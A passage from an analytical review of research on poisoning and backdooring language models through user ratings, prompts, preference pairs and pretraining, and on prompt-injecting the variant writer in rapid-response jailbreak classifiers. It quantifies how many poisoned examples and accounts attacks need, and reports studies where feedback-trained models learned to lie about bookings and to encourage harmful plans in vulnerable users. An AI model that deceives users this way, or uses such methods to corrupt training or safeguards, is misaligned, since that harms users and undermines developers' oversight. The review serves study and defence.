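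Insecure code reached 60% on this test. The model did not adopt the invented facts with ordinary numbers of poisoned examples, and even with 5,000 in a set of 10,000, the success rate was only 16%. The poster's figures for large amounts of training data are lower, at 11% for the invented animal and 8% for the false news.

When the privileged attacker supplied the false answers directly, the model repeated the falsehood in 93% of open-ended answers, so KTO can evidently teach a model a new fact from ratings. An ordinary user can't get the false answer paired with an ordinary question, because the model gives that answer only after a strange prompt, and most of what it learns seems to apply only to that prompt.

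The coding flaw may have spread more easily than the invented animal because it required a smaller change to the model's output. A model that can already write code that requests a web page needs to change only one setting, which probably appeared many times in its original training data. To describe the invented animal, it has to make a claim it would otherwise never make. If this explanation is right, users' ratings are a greater danger where the bad behaviour is a small variation on something the model already does. However, Hillel's group tested only one coding flaw, so other flaws could behave differently.

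The two kinds of test also used different training settings. For the open-ended tests, the group cut the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model, to a fifth of its earlier value and trained for three passes over the data instead of one. The group said it did this to keep the model from collapsing under KTO, which suggests that the settings behind the multiple-choice results may have damaged the model's ordinary writing. TinyMMLU might not have revealed such damage because it is also a multiple-choice test, but a developer who read a few of the model's answers might have noticed it.

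With DPO, the success rates were only 11% and 5%, although the team used the same model, data and share of poison. The abstract says that the effects "persist" under DPO, which makes them sound stronger than they were.

### Could one person do it?

Hillel and colleagues write in their abstract that "a single unprivileged user" can cause lasting changes for everyone who uses the model. For some of their results, one person could easily supply the ratings needed. If the attacker rated both kinds of answer, 200 ratings would take 200 prompts, which is a few hours' work.

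It is harder for an attacker to supply a large enough share of the ratings. Hillel and colleagues call poisoning rates of 10%, 30% and 40% moderate, but if a service trained on a million ratings, the attacker would have to supply 100,000 of them to reach even the lowest rate. Their dilution test is therefore the best evidence for the claim. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 clean ones, or about 1%, and the attack still succeeded 73% of the time, against a baseline of 34%. Researchers dispute whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. If it does, a large pool of honest feedback offers less protection than it seems to.

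The clean examples in this test came from a general dataset and probably included almost nothing about the attacker's subject, so they diluted the poison without contradicting it. On a real service, other users would ask about Apple or the Federal Reserve and upvote correct answers, which would work directly against the attacker's ratings. Other users' ratings wouldn't counter a falsehood about an invented animal, but a falsehood about something nobody asks about would also do little harm. Mixing the poison with honest ratings on the same subject would be a harder and more realistic test.

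The experiments also leave out any safeguards a company might apply before training. The attacker's prompts are unusual, similar to one another and all from one account, but the simulated developer does not look for repetition or limit how many ratings one person can contribute. The attacker can also vary the wording, and mixing several versions of the prompt improved the open-ended results by about 2.5 percentage points and made no significant difference in multiple choice. Hillel's group accepts that commercial providers' private filters may already stop the attack, and says it warned the major providers.

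On these figures, one determined user could plausibly influence which of two given statements a small model chooses, and perhaps make its code less safe. One user could not plausibly teach a model to state invented facts, because even 5,000 ratings, half of the training set, failed about five times in six. The evidence covers only two invented animals, four headlines and one coding flaw, in models of about 7 billion parameters.

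### Prompts without ratings

*The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who cannot even rate answers, and who only types prompts into a chatbot in the hope that the developer will reuse them in PPO training. This is realistic, since OpenAI used its users' prompts in PPO training for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The reward model has not been tampered with, so the attacker controls neither the answers nor the scores.

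The attack relies on the reward model's mistakes. A reward model sometimes gives a high score to an offensive answer, and PPO then makes such answers more likely. If the attacker finds prompts that reliably cause this mistake and puts the same name in all of them, the language model may learn to be offensive whenever the name comes up. Chen's group mainly used the name of a political figure. With an ordinary trigger like this, the attacker needs no accomplice, because anyone who asks about the politician sets it off.

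The attacker cannot see the developer's reward model, so they use public substitutes to find suitable prompts. One method selects existing sentences that led GPT-2, a small early language model, to write answers that were toxic and highly scored. The other puts a toxic sentence in the prompt and uses an optimisation program to find a prefix that makes the model repeat it. The second method usually worked better on models the attacker had not used in preparation.

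Chen's group tested the attack on Meta's LLaMA-2-7B chat model, using 4,000 training prompts. The test prompts were 700 toxic comments from Wikipedia, and a classifier scored the toxicity of the model's replies. The table gives the average scores.

| Poisoned share of the prompts | Selected, no trigger | Selected, with trigger | Optimised, no trigger | Optimised, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
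| Original model, no further training | 0.079 | 0.074 | 0.079 | 0.074 |
| 1% | 0.109 | 0.138 | 0.078 | 0.254 |
| 5% | 0.156 | 0.169 | 0.131 | 0.179 |
| 10% | 0.120 | 0.168 | 0.134 | 0.184 |
| 20% | 0.079 | 0.203 | 0.129 | 0.232 |
| 50% | 0.136 | 0.204 | 0.139 | 0.217 |

The paper's main result is the 1% row, where 40 optimised prompts made replies more than three times as toxic when the name appeared. Without the name, the score was the same as the original model's. The selected prompts raised toxicity by much less at 1%. But larger doses of the optimised prompts had smaller effects, and even at 50% the score stayed below its level at 1%. If 40 prompts were enough to produce a score of 0.254, 200 should not have produced 0.179. The table gives one score for each dose and no margin of error, so the best result may be partly due to chance.

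Results on older and smaller models were also mixed. In a GPT-3-style model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on everyday dialogue, optimised prompts raised the toxicity of replies containing the trigger to 0.252, compared with 0.056 after clean training. In the version with 1.3 billion parameters, optimised prompts raised the score from 0.164 to 0.199, but randomly chosen sentences with the trigger name added raised it further, to 0.256. The attack did better when the researchers changed the trigger to the name of a country or a phone. For all three names they tried, optimised prompts made replies more toxic with the trigger than without it, by 0.06 to 0.13.

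Chen and colleagues estimate that 2 to 10 attackers could supply 1% of the prompts. They base this on InstructGPT, whose users contributed about 38 prompts each on average, and on training sets of 4,000 to 20,000 prompts. Dividing 1% of those prompts by 38 gives even fewer attackers, between one and six. But a determined attacker can send far more than 38 prompts, and a developer today may collect far more than 20,000, so the estimate is a poor guide to current services.

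The abstract calls a hidden compromise of models trained on users' prompts "potentially inevitable", but the paper's discussion of its limits is more cautious. Newer chatbots may refuse many of the attacker's prompts, and finding enough that work could take a great deal of data. The reward models in these experiments were also small classifiers for offensive language or negative sentiment. A better reward model would make fewer of the mistakes the attack relies on, though none is free of them. Even so, the study shows that honest labels are not a complete defence, because a developer who checked every rating would still be training on prompts the attacker chose.

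### Bad lessons from sincere ratings

Ratings can create a backdoor even if nobody intends it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom liked answers that were bad for them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe. The model talked to the simulated users, other language models supplied the ratings, and the researchers used KTO to update the model. They repeated this cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

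The experiments used four settings. In the first, users described a temptation such as drug use or violence and rated the chatbot well if it encouraged them. In the second, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, the booking tool failed, and users who heard about the error tended to give bad ratings. The third involved users deciding whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the fourth involved political questions. In all four, harmful behaviour appeared or grew within a few rounds. The booking assistant, for instance, learned to claim it had booked the ticket. Similar behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

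A model's answers vary slightly each time, and users rate some variants higher than others. Training on those ratings shifts the model's typical answers slightly towards the higher-rated variants, and its next answers vary around the new typical ones. After several rounds, the model can give answers that it would almost never have given at the start. Williams and colleagues therefore did not have to tell the model what to say or ask it to choose at random. This gradual shift also avoids the obstacle that Hillel's attacker faced, but it requires the developer to retrain repeatedly on fresh conversations.

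Most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so the researchers repeated the first setting with only a minority of users who would. They gave those users background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The same thing happened when the descriptions set those users apart by something other than gullibility.

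The model gets the best ratings by telling users apart and encouraging only the 2% who approve, because the other 98% would mark it down for encouraging them. Williams and colleagues compare the outcome to a backdoor whose trigger is the kind of person the user appears to be. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little change even when every user was vulnerable, and no difference from the original model when 2% were.

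Adding safety data to each round of training helped little, even when it made up 75% of the examples. It improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer could have believed that the problem was shrinking. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove those in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions of the filter was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about the ticket, but the assistant learned to talk customers out of the trip instead. In the settings about temptation and politics, the filter recognised harmful conversations well, but the model still learned from the borderline ones that the filter let through.

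The study used language models to play the users, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. They admit that the setting about trying something harmful is unrealistic, because users who followed bad advice always had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation accordingly. Real people's ratings are probably less consistent than a language model's, which would slow the learning. The researchers cite supporting evidence from a study with real people by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people judging their answers.

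An attacker could try to imitate the vulnerable minority by inventing a type of user and rewarding the model for treating that type badly. Williams and colleagues list malicious feedback among the reasons that ratings can mislead, and suggest that a chatbot's memory of its users could let someone train a behaviour that appears only with their own profile. They did not test either idea. The 2% in their experiment was a share of therapy-like conversations only, so the number of ratings an attacker would need depends on how narrow the subject is. If 10,000 of a service's million ratings came from such conversations, 2% would be 200 ratings. It is unknown whether those 200 would still shape the model after the developer had mixed in the other 990,000.

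## How much poison is enough, and does the training method matter?

Researchers have not settled whether an attack's success depends on the share of the data that the attacker supplies or on the number of poisoned examples. If it depends on the share, an attacker needs ten times as many poisoned examples when a developer collects ten times as much feedback. If it depends on the number, 200 dishonest ratings could still matter among a million, and collecting more feedback offers no protection. Large services might then be the easiest targets, since they accept submissions from the most people.

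Most studies cannot show whether the number of poisoned pairs matters or their share of the data. Rando and Tramèr's thresholds, for instance, all come from one dataset of about 42,500 pairs, so 5% always means 2,130 pairs. To separate the two, researchers have to change the amount of clean data while keeping the poison fixed.

### A fixed number, at least for a secret word

The best-known test of this kind is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and several universities. The team poisoned pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text, as developers usually do. Each collection included 100, 250 or 500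 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but did not work with 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

Gibberish is easy to teach, and feedback enters training much later than pretraining, so the team's fine-tuning experiments are closer to feedback poisoning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and varied the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German when a trigger appeared. At all three dataset sizes, the attack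 success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

For the German backdoor they fitted a formula, where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $k$ the number of poisoned examples:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}}$$

By this formula, an 80% success rate takes 32 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 37 in one of 100,000. Both figures are lower than what the team measured, so the formula is unreliable for estimating how many poisoned examples are needed, but it does show that the size of the dataset mattered little.

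Training settings mattered more. When the team cut GPT-3.5's learning rate by a factor of 16, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90. In a separate experiment on partly trained models, putting more poison in each batch (the group of examples used for one update) made the attack less efficient. The team suspects that the attack requires a certain number of separate updates containing poison. If so, an attacker would do better to spread submissions out.

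Other groups have also found that an attack's success depends on the absolute number of poisoned examples, but they disagree about how many are needed. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) paired harmful requests containing a trigger with a single word of agreement, so no poisoned answer contained anything harmful. About 50 of these examples were enough in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000, for Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 also learned to give the word of agreement, but it tended to stop after that word.

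*SilentCall* (2026) reports a much higher threshold for a backdoor that makes an agent secretly call a tool. In 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success. Runs with 750 usually fell short even when those examples made up nearly half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor generally activated without its trigger too, which exposed the attack. An attacker therefore cannot assume that 50 or 250 examples will be enough for every behaviour and every model.

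The fine-tuning experiments show that unrelated data does not dilute the poison, but they did not test whether adding more honest refusals of harmful requests would, which matters for feedback. For every poisoned example, Souly's group added one example of the model refusing a harmful request that lacked the trigger. The rest of the dataset was harmless instructions, and only that part grew, so poison was always half of the examples about harmful requests, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. Tan's group used the same design. The dilution test on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had a similar limitation, because its clean examples were mostly about other subjects.

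The position of the poisoned examples in the training data also matters. When Souly and colleagues put them all at the start of fine-tuning, the clean data that followed eventually brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Developers retrain in rounds, so the effect of a single burst of bad submissions could fade unless they keep mixing old feedback into new training.

### When honest data pushes back

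The theory of preference training suggests when an attack's success should depend on the number of poisoned examples and when it should depend on their share of the dataset. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* analyses an attacker who reverses labels in a dataset used for DPO. It uses a simplified model that scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features, and training adjusts only the weights.

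If the model favours the honestly preferred answer by a margin $u$, an honest label pushes with a force of $1-\sigma(u)$ and a false one pushes back with $\sigma(u)$, like the 0.27 and 0.73 in the earlier reward-model example. The two forces always add up to 1, so reversing a label changes the total push by the same amount whatever the model has learned so far:

$$\Delta g = \beta\,\big[\psi(x,y^+) - \psi(x,y^-)\big]$$

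Here $\psi$ is the list of features and $\beta$ is the constant from the DPO loss. Now take the model the attacker wants. At that point the remaining data exerts a pull $g$ away from it, and the reversed labels have to cancel that pull. Each reversal can cancel at most $2\beta$, because the features have limited length, so

$$\text{number of reversals} \;\geq\; \frac{\lVert g \rVert}{2\beta}$$

If honest pairs contradict the attacker's aim, ten times as many similar pairs counteract it about ten times as strongly. The minimum number of reversed pairs the attacker needs therefore grows with the number of honest pairs, so the share of pairs that are reversed matters.

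Variety in the data also helps the developer. If the pairs concern unrelated things, reversing them pushes the model in different directions, so a hundred reversals of equal strength might move it only ten times as far as one. The paper uses this to derive conditions under which no choice of a given number of reversals can succeed. To check these conditions, a developer would have to specify the attacker's target, and the conditions apply exactly only to the simplified model.

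The paper's tests on real preference data were very small. One reversed 7 of 50 labels and another reversed 10 of 401, with targets constructed so that those reversals would be enough to reach them. The tests confirm that the method can find the right labels to reverse, which requires full knowledge of the dataset. They don't show how many false labels it would take to corrupt a working chatbot.

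An attacker may instead add new pairs, as a user who submits feedback does. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, worked out how many added pairs would be enough to force a chosen behaviour on a model. They assume an attacker who knows everything about the training and can construct a pair with any features. For single answers and a learned reward, one of their results gives the bound

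$$\text{pairs needed} \;\leq\; \left\lceil \frac{\lambda \lVert \omega \rVert^2 + 2\,\bar{n}\,\lVert \omega \rVert}{0.278} \right\rceil$$

where $\bar{n}$ is the number of pairs already in the dataset, $\omega$ is the set of reward weights that would produce the attacker's target, and $\lambda$ sets a penalty on large weights. The bound grows in proportion to the existing data. The 2026 paper on reversed labels takes this to mean that an attacker has to add numerous pairs, scaling linearly with the dataset.

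The formula gives a number that is always enough, but an attacker may need far fewer, so that reading is too strong. If the weights have length 1, the number is about seven poisoned pairs for every honest one, vastly more than any successful experiment used. For DPO, Nika's group also derived a number below which the attack must fail. That formula subtracts the number of existing pairs, so with a large dataset the result is negative and rules nothing out, as the group acknowledges.

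If the dataset starts empty, the term containing $\bar{n}$ disappears and the bound no longer depends on the amount of honest data. A secret trigger comes close to this case because honest pairs never contain it, so they have little effect on what the model does when it appears. That would explain why Souly's group found that attacks using secret words need a nearly fixed number of poisoned examples. By the same reasoning, an attacker who wants to change answers about Apple or vaccines, which many honest users rate, should need to poison a certain share of the data. Neither theory paper makes this argument, and a real model doesn't keep its response to a trigger entirely separate from the rest of what it learns. But the argument fits the experiments better than a single rule for all attacks.

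### Why PPO may not follow the same rule

These calculations assume that training finds the best possible model for its data. PPO may not, because it can reward a harmful answer only after the language model has written one. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't depend on what the model writes, so each poisoned example teaches it something.

The frequency of triggered prompts could matter as well as their total number, because PPO rewards refusals on the prompts in between. With 16 prompts per batch, a trigger that is in 5% of prompts appears nearly once per batch on average, while one that is in 0.5% appears once every 12 or 13 batches. If a developer adds honest prompts but runs PPO for the same number of steps, the model sees triggered prompts less often and sees fewer of them in total.

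PPO is considered the harder target partly because of this obstacle. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) is the usual source for the claim that an attacker can backdoor DPO with about 0.5% of the pairs, far less than PPO needs. Its results for one model, Mistral 7B, are less clear. The table shows the backdoor's strength, measured with a clean reward model, where higher means stronger. The attacker chose which pairs to reverse either at random or by a score derived from DPO.

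| Poisoned share of the pairs | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 0.5% | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 3.59 |
| 4% | 1.63 | 5.69 |
| 5% | 1.57 | 6.65 |

On Mistral, poisoning 0.5% of the data had no visible effect, and the selected pairs began to work at 1%. Random pairs had less effect at 5% than selected pairs had at 1%. In the same paper, PPO and DPO performed about equally when 10% of the data was poisoned at random. DPO's particular weakness may therefore be limited to attackers who can choose examples from the whole dataset, which a single annotator cannot do.

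Even a large dose of poison does not guarantee success with DPO. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* describes an attempt to make models criticise AI unasked. With 10% of the preference pairs poisoned, a Pythia model did this on 30% of new prompts and a Qwen model on 7%. Yet after training, both models gave the poisoned answer a higher probability than its alternative in over 98% of the pairs tested.

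Theory suggests the opposite about which method is safer. Nika and colleagues conclude that the further the attacker's target is from the starting model, the better DPO resists poisoning compared with training through a reward model. Their comparison is informative only when the dataset is small or the target is distant, and it leaves out the obstacle that protects PPO in practice.

### Poisoning two stages with one trigger

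Sanderson and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker poisons both fine-tuning and preference training, using the same trigger phrase at each stage. They tested Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They measured the attack's success by the share of harmful requests containing the trigger that the final model answered.

Poisoning only the fine-tuning data, with 90 examples (2% of the refusals), made the models comply with over 90% of triggered requests. Clean DPO or clean PPO then reduced compliance to nearly zero in every model. A developer who tested by poisoning only one stage would conclude that preference training solves the problem. Sanderson's group calls this mistake the single-attacker illusion.

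The results for DPO on the smallest Qwen model show how the stages interact. The example counts are approximate and assume that the group trained on all of the roughly 42,500 pairs in the harmlessness data.

| Poisoned share of refusals in fine-tuning | Poisoned share of pairs in DPO | Total poisoned examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | Up to 180 | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 640 | 92.8% |
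| None | 2% | 850 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 300 | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 450 | 100% |

Sanderson's group adds the two percentages together and compares attacks with a total budget of 1.5%. Splitting that budget between fine-tuning and DPO gave 100% success, compared with 92.8% when all of it went into DPO and 0% when all of it went into fine-tuning. The gain over DPO alone was modest, at 18 of the 250 test requests. But the percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes, and the split attack also needed nearly a third fewer poisoned examples, about 450 compared with 640. The group calls the contributions additive, which is imprecise because the fine-tuning poison achieves nothing by itself when the DPO data is clean.

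Under PPO, the attack needed poison in both training stages. On Llama-3 8B, poisoning the fine-tuning data or reversing 5% of the preference pairs had little effect alone, but doing both produced a strong backdoor. With 5% of the pairs reversed, poisoning just 0.5% of the refusals, about 23 examples, made the triggered answers clearly more harmful. The smallest Qwen model resisted the attack even with 2% of the refusals and 10% of the pairs poisoned.

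The likely reason is that a model with a fine-tuned backdoor already answers triggered requests harmfully when PPO begins, so a corrupted reward model only has to preserve that behavior. A clean reward model penalizes each harmful answer, so PPO soon removes the behavior.

This may also explain why Rando and Tramèr succeeded by poisoning 5% of the preference pairs alone, while Sanderson's group did not. The group's newer models had just been trained on about 4,500 refusals, so they probably produced very few harmful answers for PPO to reward.

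Sanderson's group argues that clean preference training deactivates the fine-tuned backdoor without eliminating it. Its own three-stage test casts some doubt on that. When the group poisoned the fine-tuning, ran clean DPO and then ran PPO with 5% of the pairs reversed, the backdoor did not come back, so if it was still in the model, that much poison was not enough to reactivate it. A backdoor planted during DPO did survive into PPO when the attacker had also corrupted the reward model. Poisoning all three stages also worked.

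The paper describes the threat as several attackers who each look harmless alone. But all the successful combinations used the same trigger, which in practice means one attacker or several who coordinate. In a separate test on Llama-3 8B, independent attackers with different triggers did not help each other.

In that test, one attacker poisoned 1% of the refusals and the other poisoned 1% of the DPO pairs. A clean reward model then scored the answers, with lower scores meaning more harmful answers. The average was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the fine-tuning trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. With both triggers in the prompt, the scores closely matched those for the DPO trigger alone. With PPO and 3% of the pairs reversed, the fine-tuning trigger had no measurable effect and the PPO trigger had almost none.

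The practical danger therefore comes from someone who can poison two stages of training, such as a contractor who both writes example answers and ranks them. A user who only rates answers can poison just one stage, unless the developer also fine-tunes on answers that users liked.

### Rewards that a program checks

When a program calculates the rewards, outsiders have no labels to falsify. In one such method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each prompt, a fixed rule scores them, and training favours those that scored better than the rest of the group. Sanderson's group regards GRPO as essentially immune to preference poisoning, but notes that Blagoev and colleagues poisoned a decentralised version in which untrusted computers generated some of the answers.

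GRPO does not necessarily remove a backdoor planted earlier in training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a model pretrained on poisoned data went through fine-tuning, then DPO, then GRPO. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, the trigger worked on 22.5% of prompts after fine-tuning, 24.2% after DPO and 20.0% after GRPO. The model had 32 attempts at each prompt for these figures, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower. When 0.01% or less of the data was poisoned, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after GRPO.

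That experiment had only one training run per setting, but the backdoor's survival through DPO contrasts with what Sanderson's group found. This is possibly because Sanderson's preference data consisted of harmful requests, where the backdoor operated, so clean DPO trained directly against it. Preference data on other subjects might have left the backdoor intact.

### How many accounts would an attacker need?

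Researchers dispute whether poisoning depends on the number of poisoned pairs or their share of the dataset, and the answer affects how many accounts an attacker needs. Suppose a developer trains on 42,500 preference pairs from its users and counts at most five from any one account, a cap invented for this example. An attacker who must supply 0.5% of the pairs needs 213 pairs and therefore 43 accounts. The table gives the same calculation for other thresholds and for a dataset ten times as large.

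| What the attack requires | Accounts for 42,500 pairs | Accounts for 425,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of the pairs | 43 | 425 |
| 5% of the pairs | 425 | 4,250 |
| 100 pairs, whatever the total | 20 | 20 |
| 1,000 pairs, whatever the total | 200 | 200 |

The dose in the 0.5% row badly damaged Rando and Tramèr's reward model, and the dose in the 5% row carried the backdoor through to their chatbot. One person could plausibly run 43 accounts, but running 4,250 unnoticed would take an organised operation.

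Whether a fixed number of examples is more worrying than a fixed percentage depends on the size of the dataset. An attack that needs 1,000 examples, as the hidden tool calls did, takes more accounts than the 0.5% attack until the dataset reaches 200,000 pairs. Above that size, it takes fewer.

The figure of 20 accounts is the least certain because it is based on a dose from supervised fine-tuning, where the attacker writes the answers. Users who can only choose between the model's own answers would probably need more, and with PPO a fixed number, however large, might not be enough. The cap of five pairs per account helps the developer in every row. If the developer counted 50 pairs per account instead, the attacker would need only about a tenth as many accounts, and two could supply 100 pairs.

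## Can reported attacks be turned against the classifier that learns from them?

People who report attacks do not set the labels, but even when a report is labeled correctly, the examples a developer makes from it can still be mislabeled. If another model writes the training examples, as Google's Simula does, an attacker can try to influence what that model writes.

### From one jailbreak to a thousand examples

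Rapid Response, which Peng and colleagues proposed, begins after a jailbreak has got past the classifier and the developer has discovered it, either by checking the model's outputs or through a report. The developer gives the jailbreak to a second language model, the variant writer. This model summarises how the jailbreak works, then writes many new ones in the same style for different harmful requests.

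The developer retrains the classifier on the original jailbreak, its variants and a set of ordinary messages. Finally, the developer adjusts the threshold, how confident the classifier must be before it blocks a message, so that the system refuses about as often as before.

Peng's group tested this on six jailbreak techniques, with Llama-3.1-70B writing 1,000 variants for each. The classifier, Meta's open model Llama Guard 2, screened the messages sent to three chat models. After the developer saw one example of each technique, the success rate of new attacks using those techniques fell by a factor of more than 240. For modified techniques, such as requests in Morse code when the classifier had trained on simpler ciphers, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 15.

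Much of this gain came from the variants. When the group retrained the classifier on repeated copies of the original jailbreaks, 12% of attacks still succeeded on average, compared with about 1.3% when it used 1,000 variants per technique. Developers therefore have good reason to let a model write most of the training data.

The retrained classifier blocked only slightly more harmless messages than before. However, the harmless messages used for training and the test messages both came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this probably helped. The result is little evidence of how the classifier would treat other kinds of harmless messages, such as exam questions or computer code. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who knew how the method worked might design attacks around it.

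### What Anthropic says it uses

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) designed such an attack in *Rapid Poison*. They describe Rapid Response as part of the safeguards Anthropic has deployed under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. Anthropic introduced these safeguards in May 2025 for models that might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though the classifiers initially covered only biological weapons.

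Anthropic's own documents mostly support that description. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company says it will sort newly discovered jailbreaks by severity and apply rapid response techniques to them, aiming to strengthen its classifiers within days to weeks. It says one of these techniques is to write variants and train a classifier on them. It doesn't say how often it uses this technique rather than others, or how many variants it makes from each report.

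A companion document, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), describes a test on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier classifier. Anthropic split the prompts by date and trained a new classifier on variants of the earlier ones. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it another hour or two, although deploying it could take days.

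The retraining also raised the false positive rate on the biology part of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks the classifier had probably begun to block more biology in general, and expects that adding harmless examples of advanced biology would correct this. Although nobody had poisoned the data, training on real attacks had apparently made the classifier more likely to block harmless questions on the same subject. An attacker can try to produce this effect deliberately, on a subject of their choice.

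### Attacking the variant writer

The attacker in Huang's study can only submit attack reports, and cannot change labels or the harmless messages. Each report must remain a harmful request, because the developer would otherwise discard it.

The attacker gets around these limits by adding a prompt injection to the report. The injection makes the variant writer output harmless text that the attacker has chosen, such as questions about law, instead of new jailbreaks. The developer's system labels everything the variant writer produces as unsafe, and nobody checks the text, so the law questions go into training as examples of attacks.

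The group used Llama Guard 4, a newer version of Meta's classifier with 12 billion parameters. Several Gemini models wrote the variants. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused, while Google lets developers adjust Gemini's safety filters. The simulated developer had 900 reported jailbreaks, 300 from each of three techniques, and the attacker could alter a few of the 300 from one technique. The variant writer produced 3,000 training examples from the 900 reports, and the developer added 3,000 harmless messages from WildChat.

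The researchers used a language model to check whether the poisoned reports would still get into the system. It classified 97% of the poisoned reports and 90% of the unaltered ones as harmful. It also judged that 88% of the poisoned reports and 89% of the unaltered ones had the same harmful aim as the original request. A developer who relied on this check would therefore have accepted poisoned reports about as readily as unaltered ones.

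Real developers may check reports more thoroughly than the study did. The language model judged only the text of each report, so it could not confirm that the altered jailbreak still worked. Google's staff reproduce reported attacks, and Anthropic's bug bounty programme automatically assesses whether an attack produced an informative answer. The study also had no human reviewers. A person who read a poisoned report through would probably notice the out-of-place instructions and several ordinary questions in it.

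### Eighteen reports

Most of the group's experiments used 18 poisoned reports. The variant writer produced an average of 3,000/900, or about 3.3, training examples from each report, so

$$18 \times \frac{3000}{900} = 60 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{60}{6000} = 1\%$$

This 1% is the share of poisoned examples in the whole training set, including the harmless messages. The system used each report three or four times, so the number of poisoned examples could be anywhere from 54 to 72. That range assumes the variant writer always followed the injected instructions, but it sometimes didn't, so the real poisoning rate was lower.

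The 18 reports were 2% of all the reports, and the 60 examples were 2% of the examples labelled unsafe. The variant writer more than tripled the number of poisoned examples, but it didn't increase the attacker's share, because it multiplied the honest reports by the same factor. The multiplication helps the attacker if poisoning requires a certain number of examples, but not if it requires a certain share. Huang and colleagues did not vary the amount of honest data, so their results don't show which it requires.

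They also write that a single input expands into "hundreds of poisoned training examples", but in their own experiments the average was about three. Their claim better fits Peng's original design, in which the variant writer produced 1,000 examples of each technique even when the developer had seen only one.

This difference makes the first report of a new technique especially valuable to an attacker. In Peng's design, someone who submitted the only known example could in principle influence all 1,000 variants. If honest people had already submitted 299 other examples, the same report would influence three or four. Developers are also in the greatest hurry to use the first reports of a new technique. Neither group tested an attacker who reports a technique first.

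### What the poisoned classifier blocked

In the first set of experiments, the attacker tried to make the classifier block any question in a certain format. The formats were plain text, multiple choice, JSON, HTML and YAML. The poisoned examples came from MMLU, the general knowledge test. The researchers tested the classifier on MMLU questions and on GPQA questions, which the attacker had not used. The table shows the false positive rates at 1% poisoning. Without poisoning, they were about 0% for every format.

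| Format the attacker targeted | MMLU questions in that format | GPQA questions in that format | Highest rate in any other format, either test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 90.5% | 85.3% | 4.0% |
| Multiple choice | 100% | 100% | 29.5% |
| JSON | 100% | 98.2% | 11.6% |
| HTML | 100% | 100% | 1.8% |
| YAML | 100% | 100% | 0.3% |

The attack worked almost as well on GPQA as on MMLU, so the classifier had learned to react to the format and not just to the attacker's questions. The attack usually affected only the format it targeted, but after the attack on multiple choice, the classifier also blocked 29.5% of GPQA questions in HTML and 15.2% of those in plain text.

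Subjects were harder to target than formats. Across five attacks, each targeting a different subject, the classifier blocked an average of 77.8% of harmless questions on the targeted subject, compared with 4.7% on untargeted subjects. The rate was 98% for professional law, 96% for econometrics, 75% for international law, 73% for machine learning and 47% for high school biology. Despite the low average for untargeted subjects, there was some spillover. After the attack on econometrics, the classifier also blocked many questions on related subjects such as machine learning.

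An attacker could use the same method against a company by making the classifier block any message that mentions the company's product. When the group targeted the word "ChatGPT", the classifier blocked 98% of harmless questions about ChatGPT and 19% of those about Claude. In another experiment, it blocked every task from a set of real software problems but none of the ordinary WildChat messages.

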